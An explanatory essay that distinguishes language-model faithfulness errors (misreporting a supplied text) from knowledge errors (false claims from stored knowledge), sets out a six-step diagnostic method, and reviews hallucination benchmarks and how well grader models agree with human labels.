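# Unfaithful to the Text or Wrong About the World: Two Kinds of Language Model Fabrication

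## The two kinds of error and the terms for them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Chatbots, search assistants and summarizing tools run on such models. The models write fluently even when what they write is false or unsupported. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is a fabrication, more commonly called a hallucination.

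Sometimes a language model has a text to work from and misreports it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) gives the example of a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountains, when the original passage places it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. A model can also have no text to work from and produce something false from what it picked up in training. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

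The Nile summary contains a faithfulness error, which is a statement that a model presents as coming from its context (the text supplied with the request) although the context contradicts it or does not support it. The birthdays are knowledge errors, which are false statements about the world that a model produces from its own stored knowledge. Fixing such errors requires telling them apart. A page with Kalai's birthday on it would probably have prevented the wrong dates, but the model that wrote the Nile summary already had the right page and still made an error.

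### Weights and context

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, is therefore a product of many small predictions:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

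A fact can enter this formula through $\theta$ or through $x$.

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the tokens that really did come next. Many web pages contain some version of "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", so a model trained on them will tend to put 1932 after "the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in". The date is stored as a tendency spread across the weights, not as an entry in a table, and the tendency may be strong, weak, wrong or hard to bring out with a given question. Stored knowledge means the facts that a model can produce in this way. Research papers call it parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so stored knowledge goes out of date.

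The context $x$ may be a document, search results, or the earlier part of a conversation. It can contain information that was not in any training text, such as this morning's email, and it has no lasting effect on the weights. Many products rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents that look relevant and puts them in the context before the model answers.

The model's probabilities depend on both the document it is given and its weights, so when it produces "1932", the token doesn't show whether the date came from the document, the weights, or both.

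Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions by scoring earlier tokens for relevance and bringing over a weighted mix of what is stored there. Feed-forward layers transform each position separately, and researchers think they hold much of the model's stored knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. So if a document gives the wrong year for the bridge, attention heads can carry that year forward while feed-forward layers raise the probability of 1932, and both contributions are added to the same residual stream. In practice, the roles of these components are less clearly divided. According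 to *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), researchers can tie some behaviors to specific layers and modules in small transformers, but this gets harder as models grow.

### Supported by the text, true of the world

The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932. Suppose a user gives a model a short history of the bridge and asks in which year, going by that document, it opened. One copy of the document has the right year. Another has 1934. (Researchers often make such altered copies on purpose. A text that someone has deliberately changed to contradict what the model learned in training is a counterfactual context.)

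| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The document supports the answer** | Document gives 1932, model answers 1932 | Document gives 1934, model answers 1934 |
| **The document does not support the answer** | Document gives 1934, model answers 1932 | Document gives 1932, model answers 1934 |

The answer at the top right is false, but it is faithful to its document, so it is not a faithfulness error. If the date came from the document, it is not a knowledge error either. The mistake was made by whoever wrote the document, though someone who checked the answer only against an encyclopedia would still blame the model.

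The answer at the bottom left is unfaithful and true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a similar case, in which the context dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, the correct year. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, argue that such corrections often don't help the user. In their example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period without noting the change. A teacher who read only the summary would not learn of the mistake. Li and colleagues make the same point about legal and medical work, where any account of a document has to preserve its errors.

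The bottom right cell is certainly a faithfulness error, but the table doesn't show where the wrong year came from. The model's weights may favor 1934, or the model may have copied the number from another line of the document, such as the date of a repair. Finding the cause requires further tests, starting with a closed-book question (one asked without any text that contains the answer), whose answer can be compared with the open-book one. The rows of the table don't apply to a closed-book answer, which can only be checked for truth, so a false year there is a knowledge error.

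A third copy of the document might describe the steelwork of the arch but give no opening year. It would then support neither 1932 nor 1934, and whether 1932 is a mistake would depend on the request. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts unsupported material as a hallucination only in tasks that require the model to stick to the text. If the user wants to know when the bridge opened, 1932 is the right answer, but if the user wants to know what year the document gives, the right response is abstention, which here means replying that the year is not in the text. The definition of a faithfulness error therefore depends on what the model presents as coming from the context.

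### How the vocabularies grew apart

Papers rarely use the table's two axes this plainly. They use two competing pairs of terms, and the meaning of one pair has changed several times.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it had a positive meaning. It referred to filling in plausible detail, for instance when sharpening a low-resolution image. In machine translation, the term came to describe a fault, namely translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*).

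The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination became established through research on summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four systems and the BBC's journalists had written the summaries. The paper sorts hallucinations by where the material came from: an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One system produced an intrinsic hallucination when it wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that mentioned Khan, London and the office of mayor but never combined them in that way. Another system produced an extrinsic one when it added the year 2016 to a story about the mayoral election. The year was correct, but it did not appear in the article.

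A hallucination in this sense need not be false. All three annotators found unsupported material in 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries, compared with 73.1 percent of the best system's, because journalists add background that they know. Maynez and colleagues assumed these additions were true and did not check them, but they found that over 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false. By contrast, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much hallucinated content agreed with world knowledge and could give readers useful background. The two results are hard to compare because Cao and colleagues worked on names and other entities, but both depend on distinguishing unsupported content from false content.

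Ji and colleagues kept the two terms but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If a summary dates the first Ebola vaccine's approval to 2021 and the source gives 2019, the error is intrinsic. The new definitions reclassify some cases. The London article doesn't rule out that Khan was once mayor, so the phrase saying he was, which Maynez and colleagues counted as intrinsic, is extrinsic under the later definition.

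After chatbots arrived, most questions came without a source document. Huang and colleagues judged the earlier pair of terms too narrow for such open-ended systems and proposed another. A factuality hallucination departs from real-world facts, either by contradicting them or by inventing something that nobody can verify, such as a "Parisian tiger" that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove to extinction. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or from the answer's own logic. This category is wider than faithfulness errors as defined above, since it includes a model that answers a question it was asked to translate and one that divides 8 by 2 and gets 3. Only one subtype, context inconsistency, involves misuse of a supplied text.

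Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, objected that this confuses hallucination with factual accuracy, and they returned to the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefined them. Intrinsic hallucinations are now those inconsistent with the input or unsupported by it, and extrinsic ones are those inconsistent with the model's training data. A model whose training ended in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. It is still a knowledge error, because it is a false statement from stored knowledge.

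Both pairs of terms are in current use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks by the *HalluLens* definitions, while *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses factuality and faithfulness. An example in the second paper shows how quickly a correct answer can go out of date. It labels an answer that the euro has 19 member states a factual contradiction and gives 20 as the correct number. The number was 19 until Croatia joined in January 2023, and 20 until Bulgaria joined in January 2026.

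### Why the two pairs do not line up

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors differs from the one between faithfulness and factuality. For example, a user asks for a summary of the text about the steelwork, and the model adds that the bridge opened in 1932. This is true, but the document does not mention it, so the addition is extrinsic and unfaithful without being a factual error.

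| Whose terms | Verdict on the added "1932" |
|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, and a factual one |
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, though not an error of fact |
| Huang and colleagues | Not a factuality hallucination; a faithfulness hallucination if an unsupported addition counts as inconsistent with the context |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination: the input does not support it, the training data do |
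| Kalai and colleagues | No hallucination, because they reserve the word for plausible falsehoods |

"Extrinsic" in the older sense therefore cannot mean factually wrong. The same sentence counts as extrinsic in Ji and colleagues but intrinsic in Bang and colleagues, two papers that share three authors.

Some surveys change the meaning of a term without explanation. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document, but their example is a user who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and gets the answer Charles Dickens. That answer contradicts the "ground truth", their term for the correct answer, which the user need not have supplied. By the definitions above, it is a knowledge error. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language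 Models*, include a cause in their definition of context inconsistency, which they describe as the model relying on its parametric knowledge over the supplied text. That is sometimes the cause, but a model can also contradict its context by picking the wrong line of a document, without using stored knowledge.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle the matter by requiring every evaluation to state its assumptions about what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority in a conflict. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might mark this as a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not. Similarly, with the 1934 document, the answer 1932 is an error only if the evaluation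 gives the document priority over the facts about the world.

The proposal is useful, but it does not quite cover everything the older terms do. Liu and colleagues count only false claims, so their definition leaves out claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts, unless the document is also assumed to be complete, as in their own summarization example. They are still right that readers cannot judge a claim to have cut hallucinations by, in their example, 40 percent without knowing what the evaluators checked the answers against. The same is true of any hallucination rate, because benchmarks define it differently.

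"Faithful" has another meaning in research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. There, reasoning is faithful if the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer. A model could write that the document gives 1932 and that the bridge therefore opened in 1932, when the date came from its weights and would have been the same without the document. The answer agrees with the document, but the reasoning is unfaithful because it misdescribes how the model reached that answer.

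## How to tell which kind of error a wrong statement is

A model might date the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1934, although its document gives 1932, either because it misread the document or because it remembered the wrong date. The two errors look the same in the output but need different remedies. Six checks, done in order, can usually tell them apart. Three compare the answer with the context and with facts about the world, and the other three ask the model the question again.

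### The six checks

1. Check whether the context contained an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. A history of the bridge that gives 1934 is therefore sufficient, and one that gives no opening year is not. What matters is the text that the model actually received, since software may have cut a long document short.

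2. Check whether the statement follows from the context. A bare "1934" first has to become "the bridge opened in 1934", because the document may mention 1934 in another connection.

3. Check whether the statement is true, using a source other than the context. If it follows from the context and is false, the document was wrong. If it follows from the context and is true, but is still the wrong answer, the model probably misread the question and gave, say, the year in which construction began.

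4. Ask the same question closed-book, in a new conversation. If the model says 1934 again, the wrong year probably comes from its stored knowledge. If it says 1932 or abstains, the context is more likely to have caused the mistake.

5. Ask again with only the relevant passage. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, point out that longer contexts bring in irrelevant text, which makes answers worse. A model that gets the year right from one paragraph but wrong from twenty pages had trouble finding the paragraph or keeping it apart from the rest.

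6. Change the value in the passage, for instance to 1937, and ask once more. Li and colleagues sort the results of such tests by whether the output contains the altered value, the original one, both or neither. If the answer becomes 1937, the model is reading the passage. If it stays at 1934, and 1934 was also the closed-book answer, stored knowledge is overriding the passage.

The table gives the typical pattern for each cause.

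| Context has an answer | Statement follows from context | Closed-book answer | With the passage alone | With the value changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Different, or abstention | Often right | Answer changes | Misreading the passage |
| Yes | No | The same | Usually the same | Answer stays | Memory overriding the passage |
| No | No | The same, another guess, or abstention | No passage to test | No value to change | Filling a gap |
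| Yes | Yes, but it is false | Often different | The same | Answer changes | Wrong document, faithfully repeated |
| Yes or no | Yes, but it answers another question | Varies | Often the same | Answer stays until someone rewords the question | Misread question |

A model makes a faithfulness error when it misreads the text or replaces a value in the text with one from memory. If the remembered value is false, the answer is also a knowledge error. If the model fills a gap in the text with something false from stored knowledge, that is a knowledge error, and it is also a faithfulness error if the model presents it as coming from the text. An answer is neither kind of error if it accurately repeats a document that is wrong, or if it is true and supported by the text but responds to a misread question.

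*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) extends the idea of a misread question to every answer given without sufficient knowledge, which it treats as an answer to a different question from the one the user asked. For example, if a problem leaves out a key detail, the model may invent the detail and solve the completed problem. This broader definition may be useful for thinking about abstention, but it groups gap filling with misread questions. The two are worth separating for diagnosis, because a clearer question can correct a misreading but can't supply a missing fact.

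A passage can be true but not answer the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) includes questions such as what California's minimum wage was on January 1, 2015, paired with a passage that gives the 2016 figure. Six open-weight models received such passages with questions they had answered correctly without one, and they switched to the passage's value 29.3 percent of the time. By the table, these answers would count as gap filling, since the passage does not contain the 2015 figure, but the model took its value from the passage. Changing the 2016 figure in the passage would reveal this.

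### An invented example with 100 wrong answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's AI assistant answers employees' questions from retrieved policy documents, and a reviewer has collected 100 wrong answers.

| Check | Answers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the context contain an answer? | 100 | Yes for 62, no for 38 |
| Does the statement follow from the context? | 100 | Yes for 26, no for 74 (42 where the context had an answer, 32 where it did not) |
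| Is the statement true? | 100 | Of the 26 supported statements, 14 are false (wrong document) and 12 are true (misread question). The other 74 are false |
| Closed-book question | 74 | The same wrong answer for 17 of the 42 and 19 of the 32 |
| Only the relevant passage | 42 | 20 become right (misreading), 22 stay wrong |
| Changed value | 22 | 13 stay at the closed-book answer (memory), 5 change with the passage but are still wrong (misreading), 4 do neither (unresolved) |

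Gap filling accounts for 32 of the answers, misreading for 25, wrong documents for 14, memory for 13 and misread questions for 12. Four remain unexplained. A reviewer who stopped after the closed-book question would have blamed memory for 17 answers. The model corrected four of those when it was given only the relevant passage, so the main problem in those cases was finding the passage.

The closed-book question also divides the 32 gap-filling answers. In 19 cases the model gave the same false answer without any documents, so its stored knowledge is wrong. If it abstained without documents in the other 13, that would suggest that the retrieved text prompted it to guess. Better retrieval could help with all 32, but an editor has to correct the 14 wrong documents because changing how the model reads them won't fix the errors.

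How a wrong answer is classified can depend on what counts as the context. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traces 79 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 working as a search agent, which ran its own searches and chose which results to open. In 76 cases, the searches returned a document marked as holding the evidence, so the evidence was available if all search results count as context. But in 53 of those cases, the model neither opened nor cited such a document. In the other 23, it opened or cited one and still answered wrongly. The searches never returned such a document in the remaining 3 cases.

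The mix of causes also varies with the questions. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reports that on one set of specialized questions, failures to retrieve the right text were common, but models almost never favored stored knowledge over the documents. The models probably had little stored knowledge of these subjects to rely on.

Giving each wrong answer a single cause is a simplification. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that runs its checks in a fixed order and assigns each answer one primary failure. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from supplied material, allows several labels per failure. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro ignored context in 56.3 percent of its failures and misused it in 65.9 percent, so at least 22 percent involved both.

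### Wrong answers with sufficient, insufficient and no context

Joren and colleagues wanted to know whether retrieval systems fail because models misuse good documents or because the documents lack the answer. They took 115 questions with contexts from standard datasets and labeled whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. They deliberately made the set hard by adding closely related material even where it did not settle the question. The context was sufficient in 54.8 percent of cases. The models date from 2024 and are well out of date.

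| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model was wrong more often when the context lacked the answer, though the gap was small for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient contexts, one answer changes a rate by up to two percentage points, and Claude's 3.2 percent is two wrong answers out of 63.

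To study larger datasets, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each context as sufficient or insufficient, after finding that it agreed with human labels 93 percent of the time. The leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model's stored knowledge supplied a missing fact. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, and a model that had learned the roles in training could still answer. A model that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

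Without context, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question in one dataset of time-sensitive facts, so it got none wrong, while Mistral 7B, a small open model, was wrong on 63.6 percent of a set of multi-step questions. Retrieved documents lowered Mistral's error rate only to 59.4 percent. Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions without context and 66.1 percent with insufficient context. They suggest that any added text makes a model more confident and so less likely to abstain.

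Gemma's figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they compare all the questions, asked closed-book, with only those whose context was insufficient, which may be harder. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, avoid this problem by comparing answers to the same question with and without a page. They asked three open models which disease a drug treats, offering "not enough information" as one of the options. Pages that mentioned neither the disease nor its broader family raised abstention by 28.5 points over closed-book. The increase was 13.8 points smaller when the page named only the family, for example by stating that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia when the right answer is a specific form, familial hyperlipidemia. About half of the extra answers given with these family-only pages were wrong.

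Rayeed and colleagues then edited pages that did name the disease. Replacing that name with the name of the broader disease family lowered abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence. So at least in these small models, partial information, rather than the mere presence of text, encouraged guessing.

Newer and larger models still answer questions when the source text does not contain the answer. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 models on 614 questions that physicians had written without seeing the reports. For 154 of the questions, the report did not contain the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 11.7 percent of these anyway, Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout each answered 26.0 percent. When a report did contain the answer, the models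 seldom missed it entirely. Answers with little or no overlap with the correct passage made up only 1.9 percent of all results. The study measures the decision to answer separately from the ability to find the answer in the report, but it does not directly replicate *Sufficient Context*, because it counts unsupported answers without checking whether they are true.

Models that add less unsupported information may also decline to answer more questions they could have answered correctly. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models gave plausible but unsupported information when evidence was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at abstaining in these cases, but it also abstained on 25.9 percent of the questions that its context did answer, compared with 6.5 percent for GPT-5.

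### Labeling support and truth separately

The checks for support and for truth need separate labels. Support can be hard to label because it depends on how much a reader may infer from the source. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, told Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents that users upload, that Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister of Singapore on January 1, 1959. NotebookLM then failed to rule out that Lee was born after January 2 of that year, while GPT-4o ruled it out. Several other systems inferred too much from a paper on gender-related concepts in search results. They concluded that a search method favored papers by male authors, which the paper had not studied. Labelers need to agree beforehand which inferences to accept. Some datasets mark borderline cases. RAGTruth counts additions that may be true as hallucinations but marks them as possibly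 true, and FaithBench has a separate label for harmless additions.

A judge model, which grades another model's output, often does the labeling. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges can distinguish whether a statement is supported by the source from whether it is true. The researchers started with correct news summaries and inserted short descriptions of people or places. For example, in a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, a true insertion calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom" and a false one calls it "a city in America". Neither description is in the article. Of the 1,336 summaries in the test set, 501 have true additions, 410 have false ones and 425 have none. The judge must decide whether each summary is faithful to the article and whether it is factually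 correct.

GPT-4o gave the right pair of verdicts on 94.9 percent of the summaries with false additions, but on only 40.5 percent of those with true ones, where random guessing scored about 32 percent. Telling the model to think step by step lowered that second score to 21.8 percent. Qi and colleagues read 30 of the mistakes it made in this mode. In 19, GPT-4o reported no hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the addition as part of the article. In one case it described the phrase "home nation of the United Kingdom", added after "Scotland", as factual but irrelevant, yet still labeled the summary faithful.

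The insertions all have the same artificial form, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact rates may not carry over to current judges. GPT-4o also wrongly faulted about half of the unaltered summaries, which suggests that it was a poor judge for this task. But the bias still matters for diagnosis. When a model's memory overrides a wrong document, the resulting statement is often true, so a judge that lets true additions pass will undercount these cases, and the system may appear more faithful than it is.

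### Where the checks can mislead

The closed-book question is the least reliable of the six checks. In the *MisleadQA* tests, Wang and colleagues rearranged the answer options for questions that models had answered correctly without context. Only 62.2 percent of the correct answers stayed correct in all three arrangements. Some of the others were presumably lucky guesses, which are common with only a few options. Rewording an open question can change the answer too.

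A single answer is also weak evidence of what a model has learned. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, and a tester who asked once would have seen only one of them, stated confidently. A model may have a fact encoded in its weights but fail to produce it when the question is worded a particular way. It is safer to ask in several wordings, several times each, and record how often each answer appears. If 1934 appears in nine of ten closed-book answers, the original answer plausibly came from the model's memory, but if it appears only once, the match may be chance.

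Stored knowledge and the document can also contain the same mistake. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested small models on passages edited to support a wrong answer. With only an instruction to abstain when the context was insufficient, the models answered 41.6 percent of these questions. A safeguard that made them abstain when their closed-book answer conflicted with their answer from the passage cut this to 13.3 percent, but it also lost many correct answers on other questions. Comparing answers cannot detect an error that appears in both stored knowledge and the passage. If a document wrongly gives 1934 and the model's stored knowledge also gives 1934, the answer looks like a faithfully repeated mistake, although the model may not have used the document. Only changing the date in the document can show which source the model used, so that check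 is worth running even on answers that the context supports.

When the tester changes the value, the model may reject an implausible year such as 1832 when it would have accepted 1937. Position can also matter. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-4o summarized altered texts, it restored the original name or term in 11.8 percent of cases near the beginning of the text and in about 1 percent near the end. The new value should therefore be plausible and appear in the same place as the old one. The tester should also change every other mention of the old value, or the model may read the answer from one of those.

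## Measuring how faithfully models use a given text

A grounded benchmark measures faithfulness errors on a large scale. The model receives a document and a request, with instructions to use only that document. A grader then checks whether the document supports each claim in the answer, regardless of whether the claim is true. Human grading is slow and expensive, so the two benchmarks described here, FACTS Grounding and Vectara's summarization leaderboard, use models as judges. Their scores therefore depend heavily on how well those models grade.

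### FACTS Grounding v2

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of four tests from Google. One of them, FACTS Grounding v2, tests how models use a supplied document. Human raters wrote the prompts, and each contains a web document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to answer only from the document. In one prompt, the document is about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for people who do that job now. The raters avoided requests that need expert knowledge or mathematics, so a failure is more likely to reflect poor use of the document than a lack of skill.

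Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each grade every answer as a whole. An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The benchmark averages the two judges' pass rates because models tend to favor their own output.

The same judges also check whether the answer meets the request, because otherwise a model could get a high score by writing almost nothing. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but the answer names no reasons. The benchmark calls such an answer ineligible and counts it as inaccurate, as if it contained a fabrication. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether a model made unsupported claims or gave evasive answers.

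Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the paper, at 74.2 percent. GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1 and GPT-4.1 45.6, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2 and 29.3. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluations.

### Vectara's old and new article sets

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. It scores the summaries with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which is trained to compare a summary with its source. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and separately reports how many articles each model summarized, because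 a model could otherwise lower its rate unnoticed by refusing the hard ones.

The original set had about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median length was 217 words and that a quarter had 42 words or fewer. A model has few chances to make an error when it summarizes a 42-word text, and the leading models' scores were close together.

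In November 2025, Vectara introduced a harder set of 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from ten fields that include law, medicine and finance. Vectara rates about half of them as highly complex; one is a passage from a chip manual about how the voltages on certain pins determine how a device starts up. Vectara also rewrote the prompt to tell the model not to infer anything or use its internal knowledge, and to keep the summary to at most 20 percent of the original's length.

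Hallucination rates rose sharply. Among widely used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. Rates were also above 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of them reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara was still updating the leaderboard in May 2026, so these launch figures are not a ranking of current models.

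Some reasoning models had done well on the short articles. In April 2025, o3-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near the top of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. Vectara had already reported that it hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering.

The two sets of scores are hard to compare because Vectara changed the prompt and the version of HHEM as well as the articles. The old leaderboard used HHEM-2.1 and the new one uses HHEM-2.3, according to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page. Harder articles probably explain part of the rise, since within the new set models had higher hallucination rates on complex articles and generally on longer ones, but the published figures don't show how much.

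### Why reasoning models might add more

One possible explanation is that reasoning models write longer summaries. HHEM judges a summary as a whole, so each additional claim is another chance to fail. If every claim in a summary has the same small probability $e$ of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the probability that a summary of $n$ claims contains at least one is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

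With $e$ at 0.5 percent, this gives 4.9 percent for 10 claims and 9.5 percent for 20. A model could therefore have almost twice another's hallucination rate even if its individual claims were just as reliable. Vectara's length limit does not rule this out, because a summary of a 24,000-word article can still be 4,800 words long. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which help identify such cases, but a proper test would measure errors per claim.

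Other studies suggest that length is not the whole explanation. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote more complete and more concise summaries than ordinary models of similar size, but the summaries were no more faithful and sometimes less so. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9 percent for faithfulness, and the ordinary version scored 95.3 percent. This is a better comparison than most on Vectara's leaderboard because the two versions share a base model. The 1.4-point drop is much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite.

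Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that long summaries can be faithful. They compared GPT-4.1, prompted in several ways, with the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 on eight datasets. Of the five systems that human raters scored, GPT-5 was rated the least concise but the most faithful.

A second explanation is that reasoning leads a model to add inferences. A model that works through an article may connect two facts, supply a likely cause or fill a gap, and put the result in the summary. On Vectara's leaderboard, this would break the rule against inferring, even if the inference is sensible. Yuan and Zhang have some evidence for this explanation. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, automatic faithfulness scores fell on all three datasets they tried, while similarity to human-written summaries stayed about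 the same. They used the same model throughout, so differences in size or training cannot explain the decline.

The same test on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no clear pattern. For scientific papers, Yuan and Zhang allowed the model no reasoning, a small amount or a larger amount, and scored the summaries with two automatic detectors. AlignScore gave 0.88, 0.98 and 0.75, while SummaC gave the same summaries 0.48, 0.48 and 0.53, so the most reasoning produced the worst result on one detector and the best on the other. With only 100 documents per dataset and one summary of each, some of the variation may also be due to chance.

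*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) examines small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied text, and reports more unsupported claims in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A model can thus reach a correct answer through steps that the text does not support. A short answer leaves out most of those steps, but a long summary has more room for them. This might explain why reasoning models did well on Vectara's short articles and badly on its long ones, although none of these studies tests that explanation directly.

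FACTS Grounding results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models less faithful. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, while o3 and o4-mini scored below it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 58 sources and found no matched comparison showing that a specific intervention improved reasoning while lowering factual reliability. Vectara's result is best read as a finding about particular models on a particular task. Extra reasoning probably harms some summaries, but the size of the effect varies between models, and part of the measured gap may come from the grader.

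### How well the graders agree with people

To test a grader, researchers need answers that people have already labeled. Much of this work uses RAGTruth, a collection of such answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models summarized articles, answered questions from passages, and wrote descriptions of businesses from structured data. Vectara used part of RAGTruth to train the open version of HHEM, and other researchers use RAGTruth to test detectors.

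FaithBench is a deliberately harder set, built from articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. It has 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 articles from Vectara's old leaderboard. Annotators marked additions as unwanted if the article contradicted or did not support them, as benign if the article did not support them but world knowledge did, and as questionable if the case was unclear. A strict grader should flag benign additions too.

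Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, ran a range of detectors on four labeled datasets. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of bad summaries a detector flags and the percentage of good ones it passes. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

| Detector | AggreFact (older systems) | RAGTruth (summaries) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
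| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
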